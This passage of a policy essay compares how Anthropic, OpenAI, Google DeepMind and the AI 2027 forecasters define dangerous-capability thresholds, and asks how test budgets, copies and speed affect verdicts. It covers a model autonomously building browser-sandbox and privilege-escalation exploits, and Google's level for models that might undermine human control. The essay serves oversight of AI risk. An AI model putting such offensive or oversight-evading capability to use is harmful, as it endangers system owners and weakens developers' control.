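Anthropic explained in 2024 that detailed methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". It also argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it still can't specify ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

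The argument about outdated methods has some merit. A budget of $1,000 per attempt bought a very different amount of work in 2023 than it does now, and a tester would learn little about current models from the five sample tasks. But Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, four of which changed a capability threshold, and it could have updated a dollar figure on the same schedule. The argument therefore better supports putting numbers in an easily changed appendix than leaving them out.

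Williams and Freund also report an argument for version 3.0 based on incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's decision in November to declare a threshold met, based on forecasts and while it was preparing to list its shares, fits this argument, though nobody can know whether it would have done the same under the old policy.

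The change made many people angry, and Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They worried that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. On balance, they came to prefer the new policy because they think honesty about real constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. They also value the new risk reports for covering models Anthropic uses only internally.

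*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, responds to the complaint that the company broke its promises. It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones. This answers the charge that the company changed the rules without notice, but not the complaint that it grades itself. A stated budget would help with that complaint, because an outside reviewer can check whether a company spent $1,000 on each of ten attempts much more easily than whether it imagined a realistic attacker.

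## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind include very few operating conditions in their capability thresholds. They let testers choose the compute budget, scaffold and number of instances, and ask them to match what a realistic attacker could manage. Anthropic gave its testers a similar instruction in 2024. OpenAI's case is especially informative because in September 2026 the company decided that a model had reached its highest level for hacking, and it published many details of the tests behind that decision.

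### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

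In hacking, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can build working exploits for zero-days (flaws nobody has reported yet) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

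Neither definition includes a time limit, a budget or a number of copies. The 2025 text does require that a "tool-augmented" model be able to build the exploits, so testers should give the model tools. Testers still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how long the model may work on each.

The self-improvement definitions are more specific. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This fixes the number of assistants but not the number of instances, since one assistant might be a single instance or fifty working together. The definition also doesn't limit the cost of running the model, so it is unclear whether a model would qualify if OpenAI could afford to run it for only a tenth of its researchers.

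OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 shrinking to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic's doubling condition is much easier to meet, since at double speed the same step would take ten weeks. OpenAI's definition has a clear time condition but no limit on compute, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up could come from extra chips.

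OpenAI's framework does consider cost when choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a field only if AI could enable some severe harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The company therefore accepts that a threat depends on who the attacker is and what they can pay, but it leaves the amounts out of its thresholds for hacking.

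### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In some fields it also sets lower Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) said earlier that it had sharpened the definitions of the critical levels, but the one for hacking is still vaguer than OpenAI's. A model reaches it if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what the attacker would have had without generative AI.

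The hacking level doesn't specify how much a model must reduce the cost of an attack. If it required a model to make a certain attack ten times cheaper, testers could compare the attack's cost with and without the model. Instead, they have to estimate expected harm, which depends on how many attackers there are, what they can spend and how well the victims defend themselves. This difficulty led companies to prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds.

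For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google specifies "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios. That is a little more helpful, because it rules out testing with a government's budget. But Google doesn't give a dollar figure, and the definition doesn't describe the scenarios.

Google has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". This is the only explicit cost condition in OpenAI's or Google's research thresholds. It is stricter than Anthropic's factor of five, so a model that cost three times as much as the people it replaced would meet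 Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

"All-inclusive" suggests that computing for experiments counts as a cost. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it does. "Any team" is ambiguous. If Google had 100 such teams and its models could replace five of them, the models would meet the threshold if "any" means "at least one", but not if it means "every".

| Threshold | Time | Budget | Number of copies or scale |
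|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking, High | None | None | None |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | None | None | "Many" target systems |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | None | None | One assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical (speed-up) | A fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | None | None |
| Google, hacking | None | None | None |
| Google, research acceleration | Faster than historical rates | None | None |
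| Google, research automation | None | About the cost of the team | The work of a team |

Both companies are more specific about research than about hacking, probably because they can compare a model with their own researchers, whose cost and speed they know. For hacking, they have to guess the attacker's resources.

### Testing for the expected attacker

OpenAI's elicitation rule is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause a given harm and how. Testers try to approximate everything that this adversary could extract from the model. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could fine-tune the released version.

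OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's capability, since better scaffolds may appear later. It says it will monitor new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. It also reapplies its framework after a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature. Letting each user run dozens of agents at once might count as a significant change, but a price cut probably wouldn't.

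Whether a model passes a test can depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a pass mark of 80% based on expert answers. Astra got 38 right, or 63%, but declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted these as correct, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. On OpenAI's test, that method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%.

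Astra therefore fails this test if refusals count as wrong answers and passes under either adjustment. The High verdict for biology doesn't depend on this test alone, since Astra passed two of the other three without any adjustment. But the example shows why a rule about elicitation is useful, because a tester who relied on the raw score would have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The rule doesn't specify how much testers should spend. OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation", but one careful team could take that to mean $500 per task and another $50,000. Its threat model for hacking covers both well-resourced actors and smaller operations, so it does little to narrow the range. In the OpenBSD search, a hundredfold increase in budget turned almost certain failure into a fair chance of success.

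Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also involves judgment. OpenAI sets pass marks, which it calls indicative thresholds, for its automated tests. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs the scores and any other evidence. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee.

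### Google's alert thresholds

Models and scaffolds change more often than Google tests them, so Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level. This threshold is meant to warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The warning may come from test scores, expert opinion or other evidence. Google then examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.

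In these tests, Google aims to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. Google is looking further ahead than OpenAI, which calls for the best scaffolds that exist now. But Google doesn't put a number on "appropriate", and the compute budget can determine whether a model triggers an alert.

Suppose Google decided that a score of 80% on some hacking test would put a model at the critical level. It expects scores to rise by up to 10 points before the next assessment, so it sets the alert at 70%. The model scores 66% with a small token budget, which doesn't trigger the alert, but 76% with a larger one, which means Google has to respond. AISI found differences of this size between token budgets in its experiments.

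A margin can also be too narrow even when the current score is accurate. AISI found faster progress in hacking at the large token budget than at the small one, so a company that calculated its margin from small-budget trends would underestimate how much models improve before the next test. Google says it may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if progress makes the margin inadequate, but it would need to measure progress at a realistic budget to notice that this had happened.

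Google argues that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into testing for them, so tests for misuse need to be conservative. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, because it is a frontier AI company. It therefore considers its own progress good evidence about the AI research levels, alongside formal tests.

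This argument is reasonable. If the company can observe what its models achieve with the chips and scaffolds it actually uses, nobody has to invent a budget for automated research. A criminal group might find a use for a model that Google never thought of, but it is unlikely to find a better way to run a frontier laboratory.

The argument is weakest for a new model. Google assesses a frontier model before its first external release, when its own researchers may have used it only briefly. The data would mostly reflect older models, or the new model in workflows designed for its predecessor. Low acceleration could also mean that researchers haven't adopted the model yet. This matters more for the automation level, which concerns what the model "can" do, than for the acceleration level, which concerns what has already happened.

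Another difficulty is that a rival frontier laboratory might be better than Google at automating research, and would get more out of the same weights if it obtained them. Google partly discounts this risk because it expects acceleration to come from models built into workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. It recommends lower security for the acceleration level than for full automation.

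### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for hacking. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued testing. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold.

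OpenAI described the operating conditions of its automated tests fairly well. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI combined the progress from five attempts at each flaw. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort in the test, so a smaller budget would not have changed that result. On a reverse-engineering test, four attempts per task gave a score of 99.2%. On ExploitGym, OpenAI reported how success varied with the number of output tokens, much as AISI did with its curves.

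These tests don't settle whether Astra meets the Critical definition, because they mostly concern known flaws or practice programs. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the ExploitBench material in training. In one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used one it recalled from the following year. The Critical definition requires zero-days in hardened systems, and OpenAI tested this in long sessions that its own security experts supervised.

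Astra worked in the standard Codex scaffold at its "Ultra" reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (extra instances that a main agent can direct). It had the target's source code and ordinary tools such as debuggers. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

| Condition | Browser | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
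| Result | Took control outside the browser's sandbox | Gave an ordinary user full control of the machine |
| Time | 29 hours, then 12 more on the official release | Within 12 hours |
| Subagents | Up to 64 | Up to 64 |
| Tokens and cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |

Astra first broke into a browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections. When the experts discovered this, they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded. It seems fair to count the exploit as the model's own work because the experts didn't help with the method, though under a strict standard their request could count as human intervention.

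These figures allow only a very rough estimate of the cost. Over 41 hours, 64 subagents could work at most about 2,600 agent-hours. Assuming that each produced output tokens at the average rate estimated for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, and that those tokens cost $50 per million, as Willison's calculation implies, the browser exploit would cost about $19,000 if all 64 worked throughout and about $300 if a single agent did nearly everything, excluding input tokens. Almost any criminal could afford $300, but $19,000 would put off many people working alone.

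The number of attempts, which OpenAI doesn't give, may matter even more. OpenAI says it ran several of these evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating-system kernel, and describes two successes. If those were the only targets, Astra succeeded every time, but if there were ten, it failed on most of them and the full cost per success would be several times higher. Counting only the cost of the successful runs would repeat the mistake of pricing the main OpenBSD flaw at $50.

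### Whether Astra met the wording

Two hardened targets are weak evidence for "many". Further evidence from Irregular, an outside company, is mixed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and in mobile devices, among other targets, so its ability extends beyond browsers and kernels.

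However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. In the browser exploit that Irregular describes, testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. Someone who read only these results could reasonably put Astra just below Critical, because the definition specifies hardened systems.

The two sets of results could differ for several reasons. Irregular may have used harder targets or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". Its tests ran without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave the model web access. Irregular may also have allowed fewer tokens, less time or fewer agents, but it doesn't state those limits. Nobody outside the two companies can therefore tell whether Astra failed on the hardest targets because it lacked the ability or because the limits were too low.

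Irregular also estimated that successful solutions cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This ratio helps compare the two models but doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend with either. A drop from $300 to $100 would mean a very different threat from a drop from $300,000 to $100,000.

OpenAI's verdict still looks sensible, even though readers can't reproduce it. A single working exploit against the official release of a hardened browser is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, whatever the budget was, and the definition doesn't set a maximum budget. The company also had reasons not to reach this verdict, since it says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

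The verdict exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning about Astra, still described changes to the framework as future work. The company released Astra in September after judging its new safeguards sufficient.

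### A negative verdict is harder to check

In the same system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High for AI self-improvement. This verdict depends far more on the unstated conditions than a finding of High would. A model that builds a working exploit under modest conditions would presumably be at least as capable under generous ones, but a failed task means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried.

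Of the tests OpenAI describes, Astra came closest to the High threshold on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them, a score of 78.05%, and one more would have raised the score to 80.5%. OpenAI says Astra's score is below its indicative threshold for High, but its discussion doesn't give the threshold, so Astra may have missed it by one bug or by several.

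The test is also small, with only 41 bugs. If they are a fair sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is about 63% to 88%. If the pass mark is in the upper part of that range, the result can't show with much confidence that Astra's true success rate is below it.

OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts Astra had at each bug. Suppose it had one, and each further attempt at any of the nine remaining bugs had a 20% chance of success. Four more attempts at each would then fix about five of them on average, raising the score to roughly 90%. A researcher who can rerun the experiment to check whether a fix works could easily run those attempts. If the model can't fix any of the nine bugs, extra attempts wouldn't raise the score.

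Other tests in the group set clear but small limits. In one, the agent had a single H100 chip and five hours to improve an existing model. OpenAI had cut the time limit from ten hours. In another, it had one H100 to speed up the training of a small language model. These limits are practical for a test that OpenAI has to repeat on every model, but the definition of High concerns a much larger scale, the effect of giving every researcher at the company an assistant.

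As Google's argument about its own research suggests, OpenAI could get better evidence by measuring how much faster its researchers work with Astra than they did in 2024, using their usual scaffolds and number of instances. That would test the definition more directly than a score on 41 bugs. The measurement would still have problems, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over a factor of 1.97 shows, and outsiders would need private data to check it.

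### The case for leaving the conditions to testers

The main advantage of adversary-based testing is that the test conditions match the threat. A novice with a chatbot, a criminal gang and a government with stolen weights can extract different things from the same model, so one fixed budget would suit at most one of them. Under OpenAI's rule, testers fine-tune a model before an open release but skip this step when users won't be able to fine-tune it, a distinction that a single number in the definition couldn't capture.

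A definition without a fixed budget also stays usable for longer. When OpenAI wrote its definition of Critical in April 2025, a budget of one agent working for a day might have seemed generous. The browser exploit took up to 64 subagents and 41 hours, so it would not have counted under that limit. Because the definition had no limit, OpenAI could apply it without amending the policy. The instruction to use the best available scaffolds becomes more demanding as scaffolds improve, whereas a fixed scaffold would soon be out of date.

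Treating results as lower bounds also gives some protection against mistakes. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra on 7 August, when it could say only that it couldn't rule out Critical. It said the model had reached that level more than three weeks later. Google's Tracked Capability Level for models that might evade oversight similarly applies if Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Under such a rule, weak testing should lead to more caution, provided the company admits its testing was weak.

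### The case against

The objection is that the developer picks the adversary, the budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and then judges the result. The Michael Dukakis Institute complains that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and assesses its own models against it, so nobody outside can say how the threshold compares with another developer's. The Institute does acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about Astra.

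A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that it gives almost no detail about the tests. This goes a little too far, since the instruction to use the highest settings and a version that doesn't refuse rules out some lazy testing. If OpenAI had published raw biology scores without considering refusals, readers could have pointed to a broken rule. They couldn't do that for a low token budget, because the framework doesn't define one.

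Developers can also change their testing procedure without changing the threshold. For Astra, OpenAI retired several older hacking and biology tests and added new ones. It did so for good reasons, such as scores near the maximum and a flaw that gave away part of an answer, but readers who want to know whether Astra is closer to a threshold than its predecessor have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that the new tests measure the same thing as the old ones.

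The Astra verdict is some evidence that a company won't always use this freedom to choose the conditions to avoid burdensome safeguards. It is only one case, though, and the evidence was hard to dismiss because a working browser exploit leaves much less room for interpretation than a score just under an indicative threshold. The freedom is most useful to a developer in borderline cases, which are also the ones outsiders most need to check.

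Disclosure could solve much of this problem without changing the definitions. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products Astra broke into, and the details of the exploits, because the flaws might still be unpatched. That reason doesn't apply to the number of tokens, the cost or the number of failed runs, which wouldn't help anyone find the flaws. Readers could use those figures to work out which attackers could afford to repeat the result and how much weight to put on a failure.

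Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This may include details of how it designed its evaluations. But the commitment covers only models that Google has already judged to meet these conditions, so it would not cover a dangerous model that was placed below the critical level because its test budget was too small.

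## AI 2027's "superhuman coder": a definition with compute share, copies and speed

OpenAI and Google leave most operating conditions to their testers. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, wrote nearly all of them into a definition. They needed a milestone precise enough to put a date on, so Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined a "superhuman coder". An AI system qualifies if the company that built it could run it on these terms:

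| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Compute | 5% of the company's compute budget is enough to run all the agents |
| Copies | 30 agents for each human research engineer |
| Speed | On average, coding tasks take a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer would need |
| Scope | All coding for AI research, in any researcher's area of expertise, but not choosing which experiments to run |

The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent that types 30 times as fast as the best engineer but then spends hours fixing its own bugs would not qualify. The definition specifies the compute budget, the time and the number of instances, but not the success rate or how much elicitation the company must do.

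### Why the forecasters wanted each term

The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Lifland and Jurkovic expected leading companies to use for running AI researchers by the time a superhuman coder arrived. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) puts the share at 6% throughout 2027 and doesn't expect it to go higher, because the company would then have plenty of AI labour but too little compute left for experiments. Without a limit on this share, a company could count agents that it could run only by stopping everything else.

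Copies and speed matter because the forecasters wanted to know how much faster research would go. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reason that coding would, by definition, become at least 30 times faster. The extra copies would speed it up further, as would having every agent match the best coder instead of the average one. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times faster in total, but they expect progress in algorithms to become only about five times faster because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret them.

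A single expensive agent, however capable, would not have this effect. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with the necessary skills would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to cost less per hour than a human engineer. The forecasters therefore made a separate estimate of the time needed to go from human cost and speed to what the definition requires. Lifland's median was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6 months.

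In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in this estimate. He had reasoned about speed and cost when he should have reasoned about speed and copies. One agent working 30 times as fast is worth more than 30 agents at normal speed, because nobody has to divide the job. The corrected calculation squares the speed, so each fast agent counts as 900 ordinary workers, and 30 of them count as

30 × 30² = 27,000

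ordinary workers for every engineer on the staff. Reaching that level would take 0.7 years on one set of data and 1.9 years on another. One of the people who wrote the definition had thus underestimated how demanding it was, by a factor of up to three.

### From chips to copies

A company can't choose the number of copies and their speed independently. Dean shows this with a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion weights. The model takes up 5 terabytes of each chip's memory. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes remain for the text the copies are working on, enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in all. To produce one token for every copy, a chip has to read all 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

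The company could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. It would then have 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the company would have only 1/440 as many, so the cluster's total output would fall by a factor of about 15.

The superhuman coder definition requires both a number of copies and a speed, within the same share of the company's compute. A company therefore can't meet the threshold with slow copies or with only a handful of fast ones.

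### Moving the date without changing the model

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company has 400,000 chips and 1,000 research engineers. Its model can do all the coding, and one copy needs four chips to work at the required speed.

- 5% of 400,000 chips = 20,000 chips
- 20,000 chips / 4 chips per copy = 5,000 copies
- 5,000 copies / 1,000 engineers = 5 copies per engineer

The 5,000 copies, each working at 30 times the speed of the best engineer, could do the work of 150,000 such engineers if there were enough useful work. The company still falls short of the definition because it has five copies per engineer and needs 30.

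Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the invented company would have six times as many chips in nearly 18 months (log 6 / log 3.4 = 1.46 years). It could then run 30,000 copies of the same model, which could do as much work as 900,000 engineers. The next table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Copies per person at the start | Copies required | Definition met |
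|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 | June 2028 |
| Half the compute per copy | 10 | 30 | November 2027 |
| 10% of the company's compute instead of 5% | 10 | 30 | November 2027 |
| 1,500 researchers counted instead of 1,000 engineers | 3.3 | 30 | October 2028 |
| 5 copies required instead of 30 | 5 | 5 | January 2027 |

Better software for running the model could halve the compute per copy without changing the weights. The change in who counts comes from the forecasts themselves, since Lifland and Jurkovic count "human research engineers" and Kokotajlo and Lifland count "human researchers". That change in wording makes a four-month difference in this example.

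The company could also meet the definition on the first day by dismissing 834 of its engineers, which would leave about 30 copies for each of the remaining 166. A company could stay below the threshold by hiring more engineers. The ratio makes sense in a forecast of how much AI adds to a human workforce, but it is awkward as a trigger for safeguards.

Waiting for all 30 copies would also be a poor way to time those safeguards. Under Lifland's squaring rule, 30 copies per engineer are equivalent to making each engineer 164 times as fast (30 × √30), and five copies to making each 67 times as fast (30 × √5). The invented company would therefore have about 40% of the coding speed-up nearly 18 months before it met the definition. Overall research speed would probably differ even less, because the company would spend most of its time waiting for experiments in either case.

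### Ngo's definition by human time

An earlier proposal, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), specifies the human side of the comparison but leaves compute open. It defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have time t for each task. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do almost any intellectual work.) A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as writing a large piece of software. Ngo also defines a (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n humans working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

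Both t and n describe the humans. Ngo confirms in a reply to a commenter that the AI may take any amount of time. He deliberately sets aside how many copies run and for how long, and suggests that a principled version would be based on the fraction of the world's compute the AI needs. He expects this to matter little, because he thinks an AI that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

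That seems right for single tasks. Even the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem used very little of the world's compute. The claim is less convincing for a whole company's coding, where the hypothetical developer had a capable model but only a sixth of the copies it needed.

The same commenter objected that an expert's one-second answer may rest on years of private study, so t leaves out most of the time that went into it. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit one expert's speciality would be an unfair test. The objection has some merit for coding. Lifland and Jurkovic mention that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. A task could therefore count as one hour or as most of a day, depending on whose time is measured. The superhuman coder definition at least settles this by using the company's best engineer as the reference.

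### The milestones that replaced it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revised forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, mainly tracks a less demanding milestone, an Automated Coder that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Working alone, it must be as productive as the project's human coders would be without any AI. The definition still limits it to 5% of the project's compute but no longer requires 30 copies or thirtyfold speed.

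| Milestone | Compute allowed | Amount of work required |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5% of the company's compute | 30 copies per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best |
| Automated Coder | 5% of the company's compute | That of the whole human coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 1% of the company's compute for research judgment, 5% for coding | That of the whole research staff, if all were as skilled as the best |
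| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | 50% of US compute for AI | Any tenth of the remote jobs it can do |

The newer definitions keep a compute limit but replace the number of copies with an amount of work. This is an improvement, because a company can do the same work with a few fast copies or many slow ones. The Superhuman AI Researcher gets a smaller share for judgment because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. The last milestone requires the skills for 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but because chips may be scarce, it requires AI to do only a tenth of those jobs at once.

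The fictional company would already have an Automated Coder in January 2027, since five copies per engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer, can easily replace the staff. Switching from the old milestone to the new one brings the date forward by at least 17 months, even though the model and chips are the same. Comparisons between the group's old and new forecasts should account for this.

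The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simpler wording, in which a company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It specifies neither a compute share nor a number of copies. Both still affect whether a company reaches the milestone, because one that could afford only a few copies would keep its engineers. However, an outsider would have to trust the company's account of what it would prefer.

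### Disputes over how to measure it

The definition states the compute, copies and speed, but not which test result would show that a model had the skill. The forecasters tried to express this requirement as a time horizon on METR's tasks at an 80% success rate. Lifland's median was 10 years of human working time, and Jurkovic's was six weeks, about 80 times less. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

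The time horizon also needed a resource budget. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that METR has no specific rule for how many resources the AI gets, so his model counts a success only if the AI is at least as efficient as a human. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, points out that the human times come only from people who succeeded, so a task that one person in 10,000 can finish in an hour counts as a one-hour task. Lifland agrees, and says he prefers to pick a suitable expert and assume that this person would finish eventually.

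METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the revised forecast for relying on time horizon. Changing one parameter, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate that parameter precisely, and that direct measures, such as how much AI speeds people up, would give narrower estimates.

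The forecasters largely accepted this. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge" and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a milestone at 20, and a doubling of the amount above 1 every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

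5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in spring 2028. If the milestone were at 32, the median in the group's full model, the date would move by less than four months. This is far less sensitive than the time-horizon method.

Uplift, like Anthropic's acceleration condition, doesn't require anyone to choose a test budget, but it is hard to measure. The evidence Kokotajlo weighed included a METR study that estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because of a bias, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average estimate was 4.

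### Using such a definition for safeguards

A threshold in this form would be easier to audit than one about "automating research". An auditor could count the company's chips and engineers, measure how many chips a copy uses, and repeat the division above. Disagreements would then be about these numbers rather than about what it means to say an AI "can" automate research.

However, the verdict would apply only to one company at one time. Another developer with ten times the chips and the same staff could run 50 copies of the same model per engineer, compared with the invented company's five. A thief with stolen weights might employ no research engineers, and the definition does not cover that case. The number of copies can also grow faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,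 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company that updated its calculation only when it bought chips would miss much of that growth.

Testing the quality term in advance is harder. If a task takes the best engineer six months, the company has to give up six months of that person's time to learn how one copy compares, although the AI should need only six days. The company could test a few copies on shorter tasks and multiply the results, but larger teams lose some output to coordination, so 30,000 copies might achieve much less than that estimate. By the time the company could run all 30,000 on real work, it would already have the capability that the safeguards were supposed to be in place before.

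A simpler condition, a limit on cost, may be enough for many capability claims. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that in March 2026 models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on one class of software tasks. The estimate assumes a budget for tokens and experiments roughly equal to what a human would cost for the same work. This limit excludes successes that cost far more than human work and doesn't depend on any company's chips or staff, but it doesn't specify how many copies could work at that price.

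The forecasters' own policy ideas don't use the superhuman coder's terms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, outline four ways for the US government to slow the development of more capable AI:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (for example, 70%) and for safety research that companies must publish (for example, 25%)
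- a limit on which models may automate AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors

None of the four, as outlined, sets a number of copies or a speed. To adjust the compute shares, the government would measure progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The shares would still limit the number of copies indirectly. At the example figures, training, experiments and AI researchers would share only 5% of a company's compute, whereas the superhuman coder definition gives 5% to the coding agents alone.

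An auditor enforcing the age rule would need to know when a model finished training and which of its uses count as automating AI research, but not how many copies are running. A company could therefore run as many copies of a nine-month-old model as it had chips for, and the invented company met the definition just by running more copies of an unchanged model.

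## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

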